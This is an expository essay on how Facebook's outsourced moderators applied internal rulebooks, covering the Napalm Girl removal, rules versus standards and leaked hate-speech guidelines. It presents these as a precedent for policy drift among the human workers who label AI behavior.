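# Outsourced content moderation at Facebook as a precedent for policy drift in AI behavior labeling

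## What policy drift is, and who stood between Facebook's policy and a decision

Content moderation is deciding which user posts a platform keeps, restricts or removes. In 2009 Facebook's moderators worked from a single page of instructions. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that by 2020 some 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and that the overwhelming majority of them worked for vendors, outside firms such as Accenture that Facebook paid to apply its policy. These moderators worked from both the Community Standards, Facebook's public statement of what users may not post, and the internal guidelines, which are longer, unpublished instructions for applying those standards to actual posts.

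AI behavior labeling means rating, ranking or writing AI responses according to written guidelines, to produce data for training or testing a model. As at Facebook, the people who write the guidelines are often not the people who apply them, so Facebook's experience may show what can go wrong.

In September 2016 the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland posted a piece on Facebook about photographs that had changed the history of warfare. It included Nick Ut's 1972 picture *The Terror of War*, usually called "Napalm Girl", which shows Vietnamese children running from a napalm attack. One of them, nine-year-old Kim Phuc, is naked and burned. Facebook moderators deleted the post. Egeland reposted the picture and criticized the decision, and Facebook suspended him twice. Facebook then deleted the picture from the page of the newspaper Aftenposten and from the account of Norway's prime minister, Erna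 Solberg. More than a week after the first deletion, Facebook reversed its decision and restored the picture.

Gillespie (2018) argues in *Custodians of the Internet* that a paid human reviewer almost certainly took the picture down, and that the reviewer made no error, because Facebook already had a policy on that image. Much of the press had taken the removal to be thoughtless or automatic. Gillespie's evidence is a Reuters report, carried by Toh (2016) in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies*. Two former Facebook employees told Reuters that trainers had used the photograph as an example of a post to remove, despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent. Facebook declined to comment on the training sessions, so the claim rests on two unnamed people. It is consistent, though, with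 the company's first public defense of the removal, that it could not easily allow one photograph of a nude child and forbid others.

The Associated Press had faced the same difficulty in 1972. An editor rejected the picture for its frontal nudity, and the head of the photo department argued by telex with New York until the two offices agreed on an exception. Facebook could also escalate disputes, through regional managers to senior executives in the United States. But in 2016 users could not appeal the removal of an individual post, and this dispute reached those executives only after a front-page protest and a prime minister's post.

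### Four places where intent can be lost

The photograph helps to separate four stages at which the intent behind a policy can go missing.

Someone has to write a policy's purpose down as a rule, and some of it is lost in the writing. A ban on child nudity presumably exists to protect children from exploitation and users from images of it. A reviewer with a few seconds per post can hardly apply that purpose directly, so the internal guidelines name things that anyone can see in a picture. Facebook deliberately chose detailed rules like these over general standards. Gillespie compares the public standards with the reviewers' instructions and finds that in the translation "much is lost and much is added."

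Trainers at a moderation site then teach the rule to the reviewers who will apply it. Suppose the guidelines had contained an exception for famous war photographs, but trainers at one site had told new reviewers to delete every photograph of a naked child. The error would have arisen in training, even though the written guidelines were sound.

Loss could also occur at the deciding stage. Suppose the trainers had taught the exception accurately, but a young reviewer who had never seen Ut's photograph deleted it as one more picture of a naked child. Reviewers usually saw a post without the conversation around it and had little to prompt a second look.

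Finally, a policy can become outdated even if its wording and everyone's reading of it stay the same, because the world around it changes. A strict nudity rule did little harm when Facebook was a network of American college students, but it did more once newspapers published there.

The problem with the photograph arose mainly at the writing stage. As far as anyone can tell, the trainers passed the rule on accurately and the reviewers followed their training. But the rule made no allowance for the photograph's "status as an iconic image of historical importance," which Facebook treated as decisive when it restored the picture (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's global policy, told NPR (2016) that "context is everything," but a reviewer following the training could not have acted on context. Gerbrandt and Howard (2025), in *Should Social Media Platforms Permit Violating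 Content that is “Newsworthy”?*, similarly argue that the underlying problem is rules that are too broad and make too few distinctions. They would have preferred finer rules to Facebook's remedy, a "newsworthiness allowance" that it grants rarely and after the fact. The rule may also have aged, since Facebook's growing role in the news is what made the removal matter so much, but that isn't needed to explain why the reviewer deleted the photograph.

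### What counts as policy drift

Policy drift occurs when decisions made under a policy move further and further from what its writers intended, even though no one with authority decided to change it.

Random error is the most common. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculates that this comes to 300,000 wrong calls a day if they reviewed three million posts. Such errors are not drift if they go in different directions. When one moderator deletes a harmless joke and another misses a threat, the policy as a whole stays roughly where it was. In drift, many people depart from the policy's intent in the same way, and they may agree with one another perfectly. An auditor who checked the removal of Ut's photograph against the training would presumably have marked it correct.

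A deliberate change of policy is not drift either, however large its effects. In October 2016 two Facebook executives, Justin Osofsky and Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would give more weight to news value when deciding whether to block a post. This was not drift, because people with the authority to change the policy did so openly.

It is also not drift when a company carries out a policy that its critics dislike. Barrett criticizes Facebook for allowing posts that denied the Holocaust, as it still did in June 2020. Senior executives had chosen to allow those posts, so a moderator who left one up was doing what they wanted, even if the policy was terrible.

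Policy drift also has an established meaning in political science, which comes from Jacob Hacker of Yale. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines it as a substantial change in a policy's effects that occurs because circumstances change while the formal rules and their interpretation stay the same. For example, a minimum wage that isn't indexed to inflation buys less as prices rise. When the people who carry out a policy change its effects by reinterpreting ambiguous wording, Galvin and Hacker call this "conversion", though they grant that the two often overlap. Their definition of drift covers only rules that become outdated, whereas policy drift at Facebook could also begin in how the rules were written, taught or applied. Their definition is broader in one respect, since it includes cases where opponents in power deliberately weaken a policy by blocking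 updates.

By this definition, the napalm photograph is a clear case of lost intent but a doubtful case of drift. Dave Willner and Jud Hoffman, who led the writing of Facebook's early guidelines, had deliberately made no general exception for news, and the trainers' explanation suggests that someone had noticed the photograph's historical importance and set it aside. Whether the removals carried out the policy's intent depends on whose intent counts. They did more or less what the people who drafted the rules meant, but not what the executives who answered for the policy meant. Osofsky called the decision a "mistake", and Bickert said that the picture "definitely belonged on the site." The executives may have discovered in September 2016 what their own rule required, or they may have changed their minds under pressure, and their public statements fit both accounts. The same ambiguity will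 recur wherever a policy has more than one author. There is also no sign that a gap grew, since Gillespie writes that Facebook had encountered the image many times before and already had a position on it.

### The people in the chain

Facebook's policy passed through a chain of people before it was applied to a post, and most of them did not work for Facebook. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes the lower part of this chain most fully. It is an investigation of a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the vendor Cognizant ran for Facebook. Other vendors' sites may have differed in detail.

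| Role | Employer | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy team | Facebook | Writes and amends the Community Standards and the internal guidelines |
| Vendor managers | Facebook and the vendor | Facebook's managers oversee the contract; the vendor's managers run the site |
| Trainers | Vendor | Teach the policy to new moderators |
| Subject matter experts | Vendor | Answer moderators' questions during the shift |
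| Moderators | Vendor | Decide whether a post breaks the rules, and which rule |
| Quality auditors (QAs) | Vendor | Judge a sample of moderators' decisions again |
| Facebook's own auditors | Facebook | Judge a sample of the QAs' decisions again |

Bickert headed the policy team, which had more than 100 members by 2020. She told Barrett that they wrote very specific rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Toh names five executives above the team in 2016, including Bickert and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, who took the hardest cases and sometimes overruled the written policy.

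Facebook did not supervise moderators directly. Arun Chandra, the vice president in charge of these outsourced operations, told Barrett that "the day-to-day management is done by the partners themselves," meaning the vendors. The vendors therefore did much of the training. In Phoenix it lasted about four weeks, and trainees practiced by judging real posts in front of the class. Christopher Gray, who moderated for the vendor CPL Resources in Dublin, remembered eight days of slides that a CPL employee presented by rote, though Facebook calls the training extensive.

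A Phoenix moderator spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. The moderator had to decide whether the post violated the policy and for what reason, and correctly removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error. Moderators with questions raised a hand, and a subject matter expert walked over. The expert was another contractor, who earned a dollar an hour more and whom the vendor expected to know the policy better. In principle, harder questions could be escalated to Facebook.

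Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of one moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for audit. A quality assurance worker (QA), who earned a dollar an hour more than the moderator, judged them again, and full-time Facebook employees then reviewed some of the QA's judgments. The moderator's accuracy score was the share of sampled decisions with which the auditors agreed.

The people who knew what the policy was for were thus at the two ends of the chain. A moderator in the middle learned the policy from other vendor employees, asked them questions about it, and answered first to an auditor from the same vendor. A misreading that took hold at one site could pass through several people before anyone from Facebook saw it. The arrangement alone doesn't show whether this happened, or how often.

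### What the evidence consists of

Facebook kept most of this work out of public view, and the evidence comes in pieces of uneven quality.

Leaked files are the strongest evidence of what Facebook's internal guidelines said. Versions reached Gawker in 2012, Süddeutsche Zeitung in 2016 and the Guardian in 2017, so outsiders can read the wording moderators were given. A leaked slide shows the text on one date, but not how a trainer explained it or how closely moderators followed it.

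For that, we have to rely on workers. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees in Phoenix, where about 1,000 people moderated for Facebook. All had signed nondisclosure agreements, and he gave them pseudonyms, so their stories are hard for anyone else to check. After he told Facebook about the interviews, the company invited him to see the site. A spokeswoman there told him the stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors, and five volunteers spoke well of the job with their boss beside them. Neither the interviewees nor the volunteers are a fair sample. Facebook refused to let Barrett visit, so he spoke only with former moderators. They may well be right about how the audits worked, but they had reasons to remember them as unfair, since some had lost their jobs over their accuracy scores and some were suing Facebook.

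The company's own replies tend to support the opposite view, but they omit much. Facebook would not tell Barrett what share of its moderators it outsourced or how quickly they left.

Ethnography and long academic interviews depend less on scandal. Sarah Roberts of the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied moderators this way, and Gillespie interviewed members of the policy teams at Facebook and YouTube, whom outsiders rarely reach. He still describes his account of who does the work as the best he could piece together.

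The main weakness of this material is that it over-represents failures. Del Harvey, then in charge of trust and safety at Twitter, complained to Barrett that no one writes a long story about the harm that successful moderation prevented. A 2017 exercise by the news organization ProPublica suggests how strong the effect can be. ProPublica asked its readers for posts they thought Facebook had misjudged, received more than 900, and put 49 to the company. Facebook admitted to mistakes in 22, or 45 percent. A year later, Zuckerberg put the error rate for moderators' decisions in general at a little over 10 percent. Both figures come from Facebook's own judgment of its errors, and much of the gap between them is probably due to how ProPublica found its cases.

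Accounts of this kind can show that a rule's meaning changed at a particular site, and often how, but they are a poor guide to how common such changes were. They are also likely to miss drift that bothered nobody who could publicize it. The deletion of Ut's photograph became known because the people who posted it included a journalist, a newspaper and a prime minister.

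## Why Facebook replaced general standards with detailed rules

The rule behind the removal of Ut's photograph was part of a long set of internal guidelines that Facebook began writing in about 2009. Until then, its moderators had relied mostly on intuition. The legal scholar Kate Klonick describes this change in *The New Governors* (2018), drawing largely on interviews with people who wrote and taught the guidelines.

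Charlotte Willner, one of Facebook's first moderators, told Klonick that most of her early training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down." The written policy was a one-page list of things to delete. Dave Willner, now her husband, joined about a year after her and remembered that the list covered "things like Hitler and naked people." He didn't think any item on it was wrong, but nobody had written down why those things were there. (Klonick's dates for his arrival conflict: she has him joining in November 2009 but his group forming in late 2008. The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can’t Fix Itself* (2020) supports the earlier date.)

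An instruction like Charlotte Willner's can work when moderators and users are alike. In 2009, according to Vice's *The Impossible Job* (2018), twelve people moderated for more than 120 million users. Most moderators worked in Palo Alto and were much like the typical user, whom Dave Willner still thought of as an American college student. Content that upset a moderator would therefore usually upset users too.

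But a gut reaction is a poor guide to a post that is both horrible and important. In June 2009 a paramilitary group in Iran killed a protester, Neda Agha-Soltan, and a video of her death spread on Facebook. Anyone following "Feel bad? Take it down" would have deleted it. The company decided to leave it up, and Willner recalled this as the moment he understood what the site was for.

To replace the list, Willner used its items and his own experience to infer the logic behind it, then turned that logic into instructions. His first draft, from 2009, was roughly 15,000 words long. Whoever compiled the original page may have had reasons that Willner never learned, so the intent behind Facebook's first rulebook was partly his reconstruction.

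Jud Hoffman then joined as global policy manager, and the two men turned the draft into working guidelines, which had grown to more than eighty pages by the time Klonick wrote. Hoffman also wanted Facebook to publish some rules for users, and these became the Community Standards. In the early years, the internal guidelines largely came first and helped to shape the public ones.

Meanwhile the moderators were becoming less alike. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and began sending some moderation to outside firms, and in 2010 it opened another in Hyderabad, India, with an outsourcing partner. Hoffman told Klonick that vendors handled only a small part of the reports that year. So Willner had drafted the rules before Facebook outsourced moderation on a large scale, although the rules must have made that outsourcing much easier.

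YouTube's rules grew in a similar way. In mid-2006 a team of ten worked in shifts from one page of bullet points on topics such as animal abuse, blood and visible nudity. By that autumn moderators, lawyers and policy executives had expanded the page into a six-page booklet. The company then added exceptions. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at YouTube's owner, Google, described taking down an untitled video of a brutal beating, then restoring it because it turned out to show an Egyptian protester. The company had to write another exception to its ban on violence. By 2011 users were uploading 48 hours of video a minute, up from 20 two years earlier. YouTube had outsourced moderation by then, and its moderators worked from a booklet of rules and exceptions that the company kept revising.

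Klonick says both companies made the change because they had more users and posts, their users were more varied, and they were hiring moderators from many different backgrounds.

### What rules and standards cost

Klonick describes the change using legal theory's distinction between standards and rules. A standard, such as "Don't drive too fast," states a purpose and leaves people to judge how it applies. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule because it depends on an observable fact, so applying it takes little judgment.

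General standards and detailed rules produce different kinds of mistakes. A police officer enforcing the standard "don't drive too fast" can stop someone doing 60 in thick fog and ignore someone doing 70 on an empty road. He can also stop drivers he dislikes. A rule that sets the limit at 65 leaves much less room for prejudice, but it permits the dangerous driving in the fog and forbids the harmless driving on the empty road. Lawyers call such a rule underinclusive in the first case and overinclusive in the second.

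In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) analyzed the choice in economic terms, mainly as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work in advance if they write a rule, whereas under a standard a judge does it after somebody has acted. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to apply, both for judges and for people who want to know beforehand what they may do. So a rule is more efficient when the same question comes up very often.

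Facebook handled enough reports for a detailed rule to save more time than it took to write. If the policy team spent 1,000 hours turning a standard into a rule, and the rule saved moderators ten seconds per post, they would save 1,000 hours after 360,000 posts. Users were flagging more than a million items a day in 2016, so if only one report in a hundred fell under this rule, that would take about five weeks.

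Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule than with a standard, because they can easily find out what a rule requires. Facebook's users got little of this benefit for years, because the company did not publish its detailed guidelines until April 2018 (Bickert 2018, *Why Do You Leave Up Some Posts But Take Down Others?*). Even then, according to Vice, the company left out some of the exact lines that moderators had to apply.

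Kaplow points out that whether a norm is a rule or a standard doesn't determine how detailed it is. "Delete every photograph of a naked child" is a very crude rule, while a judge applying a standard may weigh a dozen circumstances. In a court system, that effort also helps later judges, who can use the decision as a precedent. Klonick found that Facebook did not expect moderators to reason from earlier decisions, so one moderator's careful answer did not help the next. The policy team did accumulate something like precedents, by settling thousands of crises over a decade and writing up many of the results as rules.

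### The argument from consistency

Cost was not the reason that Willner and Bickert stressed. They wanted moderators to reach the same decision on the same post, whoever happened to open it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Moderators must agree with one another.
2. People from different backgrounds do not agree on what is "racist" or "mean".
3. They can agree on features that anyone can observe in a post.
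4. So the policy must name observable features.

Facebook needed its moderators to agree. "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy," Willner told Vice. If the decision on a post depends on who reviews it, users cannot know what is allowed, and the policy team cannot reliably change outcomes by changing the text. A company can also check whether moderators agree even when nobody can say what the correct answer is. Bickert admitted this difficulty in an op-ed quoted by Fortune (2017), where she described looking for "right answers, even when there aren't any."

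The need for worldwide agreement came from the way Facebook had built its product. Willner told Klonick that regional rules would not work because Facebook has no "places". If a Greek user insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reports the insult, it is unclear whose rules should apply. A site made up of separate forums can tolerate more variation. At least one large rival, MySpace, could too. It banned Holocaust denial in 2009 and gave its moderators wide latitude to delete it. Facebook itself made exceptions for some countries' laws. It needed a good deal of consistency, but less than its executives implied.

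The claim that people disagree about words like "racist" is based partly on a test. Willner said Facebook had compared the decisions of moderators who judged posts independently and found that they often differed. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much the moderators disagreed or whether more training would have reduced the disagreement. His own example depends little on differences in background. He imagined telling forty college students to delete all racist speech, and expected them to disagree about what that covered.

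In 2010 or 2011, Facebook gave new moderators in India a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with a general instruction, in the old style, to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Hoffman recalled that within a day or two the team was wrongly removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

Klonick presents this as a case of cultural bias, which seems right, but these moderators disagreed with Facebook and do not appear to have disagreed much with one another. Their errors went in one direction, so the episode looks more like the beginning of policy drift than like random error, and it began with a standard rather than a rule. When Facebook worried about consistency, it was therefore also worrying that moderators would consistently apply values other than Facebook's own, which Klonick describes as distinctly American.

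There is also evidence that training can produce agreement on questions of judgment. Klonick cites experiments in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave people legal problems containing irrelevant but politically charged facts. Judges largely agreed on the answers, and lawyers agreed to a lesser degree. Law students and members of the public tended to follow their politics. Klonick concludes that people can learn to apply rules neutrally. But the judges had years of professional experience, while Facebook's moderators had days or weeks of training. Longer training could in principle have increased agreement among the moderators, but it would have cost Facebook much more per moderator.

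Willner's best-known example illustrates the claim that people can agree on what they see. Moderators cannot follow an instruction to delete pictures of "ugly clothes", he said, but they can delete "photos with orange hats in them." Rules based on visible features worked fairly well for nudity but less well for art, since, in his words, "there are no art pixels." He therefore treated art as an exception to the bans on nudity, racism and violence, so that moderators had to decide whether a picture was art only when it might otherwise break a rule.

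Hoffman found hate speech harder. Bickert says Facebook allows people to use a racial slur about themselves as a form of empowerment, but the same word can be an attack. Hoffman thought it almost impossible to turn that difference into an objective test. For threats, his team tried to turn context into a checklist. A threat counted as credible if it specified three of four things: the time, the place, the method and the target. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve arguably specifies three, but a leaked version of the guidelines listed it as not credible. To reach that answer, a moderator has to go beyond the checklist and notice that nobody can carry out the threat.

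Moderators still had to use judgment in other cases too. They told Vice that they had to decide whether a photograph showed "cleavage" as Facebook defined it, or whether a post was sarcastic, and that they constantly asked one another how to interpret hate speech cases. Rules that name observable features seem to reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Still, moderators may agree perfectly on the wrong thing. The orange hat in Willner's example is a proxy, a visible feature that matters only because a rule-writer hopes it will usually accompany what Facebook cares about.

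Software meant to detect pornography actually detects naked bodies, and Gillespie warns that as it improves, a platform may be tempted to ban all nudity because that is what the platform can measure. Twitter's engineers noticed early on that reported harassment often looked like spam, with rapid, repeated messages from new accounts. They could detect that pattern, but much harassment did not fit it. Platforms presumably face the same temptation when people with checklists do the detecting.

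Willner and Bickert argued, in effect, that a subtle distinction protects nobody if moderators cannot apply it consistently. Bickert told Vice that Facebook asked reviewers whether a post met listed criteria, rather than whether it was hateful, because a reviewer in California might judge hatefulness differently from one in Dublin. Guy Rosen, a vice president of product management, said that each new exception or nuance might bring "lower accuracy and more errors."

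How well a detailed rule works depends on how closely it matches the decisions the policy was intended to produce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moderators working from a standard make the intended decision 80 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68 percent of posts. Now suppose they work from a rule that gives the intended decision on 85 percent of posts, and they follow it correctly 98 percent of the time. They will agree 96 percent of the time and make the intended decision about 84 percent of the time, so the rule is better on both counts. But if the rule gives the intended decision on only 75 percent of posts, moderators will make that decision just 74 percent of the time, which is worse than under the standard. They will still agree 96 percent of the time, so a company that measured only agreement could not tell which rule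 was better.

When a rule produces errors, the policy team can correct many of them at once by changing a sentence, but someone has to notice them first.

### Bullying as a standard and as a rule

Hoffman's account of the bullying policy illustrates the trade-off. Written as a standard, the policy might read "remove posts that bully people." Hoffman said that bullying traditionally involves a difference in social power and a history of contact between two people, but a moderator looking at one reported post can't see either.

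His team therefore generally settled on a rule that Facebook would remove a post if the person reporting it said it was about them and they didn't like it, provided they were not a public figure. A moderator could apply this rule without knowing anything about the relationship.

Sometimes the rule works better than the standard. Suppose a girl's classmates have mocked her clothes for months, and one of them writes "nice shoes" under her picture. A moderator asked to look for bullying sees a compliment and leaves it up. Under the rule, the moderator removes the comment if the girl reports it.

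But suppose that a woman names her former manager, a private individual, and writes that he groped her at an office party. He reports the post. The rule requires the moderator to delete it. Under the standard, many moderators would leave it up because he held the power and a ban on bullying is hardly meant to protect him. Others might delete it because they cannot tell whether the accusation is true. The rule produces more consistent decisions, but if the accusation is true, they help the wrong person. The rule is brittle because it gives a clear answer in a case its writers did not foresee, and that answer defeats its purpose.

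Facebook had the same difficulty with similar posts during the #MeToo movement, though the wording of its rules had probably changed since Hoffman's time. Vice reported in 2018 that many women's accounts of abuse and harassment technically broke the rules, but the policy team thought it important that people could share them. James Mitchell, who led the team that handled urgent cases, wondered how to reconcile such posts with the bullying policies. His team might decide on a single post, and the policy team would then try to adjust the rules.

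Hoffman told Klonick he was "positive" that people were exploiting the rule, and he still didn't know whether his team had made the right decision.

### Training below, judgment above

Detailed rules also changed what moderators needed to know. Sasha Rosse, who trained the first Hyderabad team with Willner, wanted instructions clear enough to teach the job to someone deep in the Amazon who knew nothing beyond their own village. Klonick compares the training to that of judges, who learn to set their own reactions aside. She also mentions chicken sexers, who learn to sort day-old chicks almost instantly. The second comparison seems closer to what Rosse had in mind, because judges are also supposed to recognize when a rule fits a case badly, which requires knowing something about the world the case comes from.

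Facebook kept that kind of judgment but reserved most of it for people higher up. Klonick describes three tiers. Tier 3 moderators, typically in call centers in countries such as the Philippines, India and Ireland, did most of the daily work and could remove a post, leave it up or escalate it. Tier 2 moderators supervised them, handled urgent matters such as threats of suicide, and checked a sample of their decisions. Tier 1 consisted mainly of lawyers and policymakers at the company's American offices. A former Tier 2 supervisor, who worked at Facebook until 2012, remembered few levels between an ordinary moderator and headquarters: "If I had doubts on something, I'd just send it up the chain."

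By 2018, when no written rule covered a case, Mitchell's team sometimes made what Vice calls "spirit of the policy" decisions, based on what the policy was for. Senior staff could thus still use something closer to standards, while moderators worked from rules.

This arrangement works only if the right cases reach the top. Facebook often gave the same post to several Tier 3 moderators, and a Tier 2 moderator reviewed it if their decisions differed. This procedure misses posts on which all the moderators follow a clear rule to a bad result. The reviewers who deleted Ut's photograph had little reason to escalate it, because they had already been trained to remove it.

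## What the leaked rulebooks contained and where their rules failed

Facebook expected moderators to follow its written rules even when the result looked wrong to them. A mistake in the rules could therefore affect every decision that relied on them, however careful the moderators were. Outsiders can look for such mistakes because the internal guidelines leaked several times between 2012 and 2018.

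### The leaks

In February 2012 Gawker published "Abuse Standards 6.1," a manual of several pages from an aggrieved worker on oDesk, a site where companies hired freelancers. Social Media Collective's *The dirty job of keeping Facebook clean* (2012) compares it with the public Community Standards. Facebook told users that it would remove anything "inappropriately sexual," while it instructed the freelancers to delete any obvious sexual activity, even if hands or clothes hid the nudity, but to allow kissing and groping. It also had them delete maps of Kurdistan and pictures of burning Turkish flags, under the heading "international compliance."

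Leaks in 2016 and 2017 exposed Facebook's rules on hate speech and threats. Süddeutsche Zeitung published excerpts in December 2016. In May 2017 the Guardian reported on more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. The Irish Times ran the same article as *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. In June ProPublica published the slides that taught moderators which groups to protect from hate speech.

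Facebook published its own version of the rules in April 2018 and gave users their first right to appeal decisions on individual posts, as Bickert announced in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018). In May, Vice's technology site, Motherboard, obtained training slides on American hate groups that were more detailed than the published text.

Another large leak came in December 2018, when a Facebook employee who thought the company had too much power and too little oversight gave more than 1,400 pages to a reporter. The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* describes dozens of unorganized PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets, with 200 pages on hate speech alone. Different parts of the company had written them, and there was no master file. The New Yorker later described an internal wiki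 of about 12,000 words under 24 headings, with links to supplementary materials. Facebook may therefore have kept its general rules in one central text but scattered its rules for particular countries and groups across many files.

Many of the leaked rules sound absurd, but that doesn't show that they failed. The 2012 manual allowed pictures of crushed heads "so long as no insides are showing," as EFF, the digital rights group, pointed out. That rule may separate bearable pictures from unbearable ones fairly well. Social Media Collective argues that specific rules always sound sillier than general ones, and gives the example of *American Pie*, whose makers got a milder film rating by cutting a sex scene with a pie from four thrusts to two. To show that a rule failed, we need a case where following it led to a result that went against its purpose.

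### Why Facebook protected "white men" but not "black children"

The best-known example of a brittle rule comes from a slide in ProPublica's collection. Facebook asked moderators which of three groups it protected from hate speech (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

The basic formula, as News Sniffer preserves it in an archived news report, was "Protected category + attack = hate speech." A moderator applied it roughly like this:

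1. Check whether the post contains an attack. Facebook recognized seven types: calls for violence, calls for exclusion, calls for segregation, degrading generalizations, dismissing, cursing and slurs.
2. Identify the traits that define the group under attack, and look up each one. Facebook protected race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Gizmodo lists the traits it did not protect, which included age, occupation, social class, appearance and political ideology.
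3. Combine the results. If Facebook protected every trait, it protected the group. If even one trait was unprotected, the group was only a "subset," and users had much more freedom to attack it.

(Accounts of the leaks conflict on age. In its summary of the 2016 documents, Digital Trends reports extra protection for young people and senior citizens. Facebook may have changed the list, or the summary may be wrong.)

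| Group | Traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Race (protected), sex (protected) | Protected |
| Black children | Race (protected), age (unprotected) | Not protected |
| Female drivers | Sex (protected), driving (unprotected) | Not protected |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religious affiliation (protected), radicalization (unprotected) | Not protected |

Each part of this had a sensible reason. Facebook protected all races and sexes equally because it wanted one policy for the whole world. If it had protected only disadvantaged groups, moderators would have had to decide who was disadvantaged in each place. Hindus, for example, are a large majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan. Facebook left out occupation and political ideology, presumably so that people could insult bankers and socialists. Groups defined by two protected traits had to be protected too, or users could have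 freely attacked Jewish women.

That left groups with one protected and one unprotected trait. Someone familiar with the decision told ProPublica that subgroups such as "female drivers" had not seemed especially sensitive, and that Facebook's default was to allow speech. If Facebook had protected any group with at least one protected trait, moderators would have had to delete "Russian generals are butchers," because it generalizes about people of one nationality. Requiring every trait to be protected kept a lot of legitimate criticism on the site.

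In effect, Facebook treated the unprotected trait as the reason for the attack. People who insult Russian generals often do object to what generals do, but people who insult black children rarely do so because they are children. The rule was also easy for racists to evade, since a user could often turn a forbidden attack into a permitted one by adding an adjective.

Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, told ProPublica that the rules would "protect the people who least need it" and deny protection to those who do. Her criticism combines two complaints. Facebook protected white men because it had deliberately chosen to treat all races and sexes alike, and one can think that a bad policy without finding fault in how Facebook wrote it down. But its treatment of black children was a failure even by its own standards, because the company wanted to remove racist attacks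 on everyone.

Brittle rules fail in cases that their writers did not foresee, but someone at Facebook may have foreseen this one. Whoever made the slide put black children on it, probably because the surprising answer would teach moderators to follow the rule literally. The rule seems to have been brittle when Facebook adopted it, with female drivers in mind. By the time of the slide, someone at Facebook knew about the problem and was teaching the result as the right answer. We don't know whether that person had the authority to change the rule, or ever told anyone who did.

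ProPublica also used the subset rule to explain two of Facebook's decisions. After a terrorist attack in London in June 2017, Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, called for killing all "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left the post up. A month earlier, Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, had written that all white people are racist. Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days. The explanation fits Delgado's case better than Higgins's. Gizmodo, which read the same slides, reported that Facebook forbade calls for violence even against subsets. If that is right, the rules required moderators to remove Higgins's post, and the moderators who left it up either made a mistake or had other instructions.

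### Autism, migrants and the definition of an attack

Deciding which traits to protect caused problems even without combinations. A Phoenix moderator told Newton that he had to leave up "Autistic people should be sterilized" because autism was not a protected characteristic, though he would have removed "Men should be sterilized." Yet the 2017 list included "serious disability," so the decision depended on whether autism counted as serious. Newton doesn't report who decided that it didn't. The rule's purpose could have been lost when the policy team wrote it or when trainers at the site taught it. Either way, the failure was a bad one because several governments sterilized disabled people by force in the twentieth century. Facebook could have fixed this case by deleting "serious" or naming autism.

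Facebook created a "quasi-protected" category for migrants after large numbers of Syrian refugees reached Europe and, according to Digital Trends, after public pressure in Germany. Users could not call for violence against migrants or dehumanize them, but they could call for their exclusion and make other degrading generalizations. Full protection would have banned calls for exclusion such as "Close the border," which is an ordinary political position, and so removed one side of a public debate.

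Moderators then had to tell dehumanizing insults from merely degrading ones, and Facebook told them to use grammar to do it. Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth," because the rules banned comparing migrants to filth or disease "in the noun form." The distinction makes some sense, since the adjective describes people and the noun equates them with a thing. But a reader who sees a neighbor called filthy is unlikely to find the adjective much less offensive. Facebook also had to apply the distinction in more than 50 languages, and nouns and adjectives don't work the same way in all of them.

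Facebook defined attacks just as literally. A user posted a photograph of a black man with a fried chicken bucket on his head, with a caption in mock dialect about food stamps and watermelon. Facebook told ProPublica that the post could stay because it contained no specific attack on a protected group. But Newton mentions that a moderator once removed an excerpt from the Declaration of Independence because it contained the phrase "Indian savages," though Facebook later made an exception for Thomas Jefferson.

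ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* reports that Facebook added age to the protected traits in its hate speech rules after the 2017 leak, so black children, the example in the headlines, became a protected group. Facebook kept its method of combining traits, however, so the rules still allowed attacks on poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers.

Facebook also continued to protect white men. In 2019 it deleted a post that a user named Wysinger had written about racism because the post was aimed at "white men," and it warned her that posting it again would bring a 72-hour ban, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020). In January 2019 Facebook had added an exception for people who had just been through a breakup. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but Newton reports that "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all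 men" no longer did. The exception makes sense because someone in that position is mostly expressing hurt, but it helps only users who mention the breakup in the post.

### Blunt proxies

Proxies caused trouble well beyond hate speech. Dave Willner had said that no visible feature makes a picture art, and had left moderators to judge. By 2017 Facebook's rules, as shown in the Guardian's files, relied on a visible feature. They allowed "handmade" art that showed sexual activity and banned digital art that did the same. This presumably kept computer-generated pornography off the site while allowing oil paintings. It also banned serious digital art that showed sex and allowed pornography drawn in pencil.

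Facebook also treated anyone with more than 100,000 followers on a social media platform as a public figure and gave them less protection from abuse than private people. This works for most politicians and film stars, but a teenager whose video becomes popular can pass 100,000 followers in a weekend, and she would lose protection just when strangers started writing to her.

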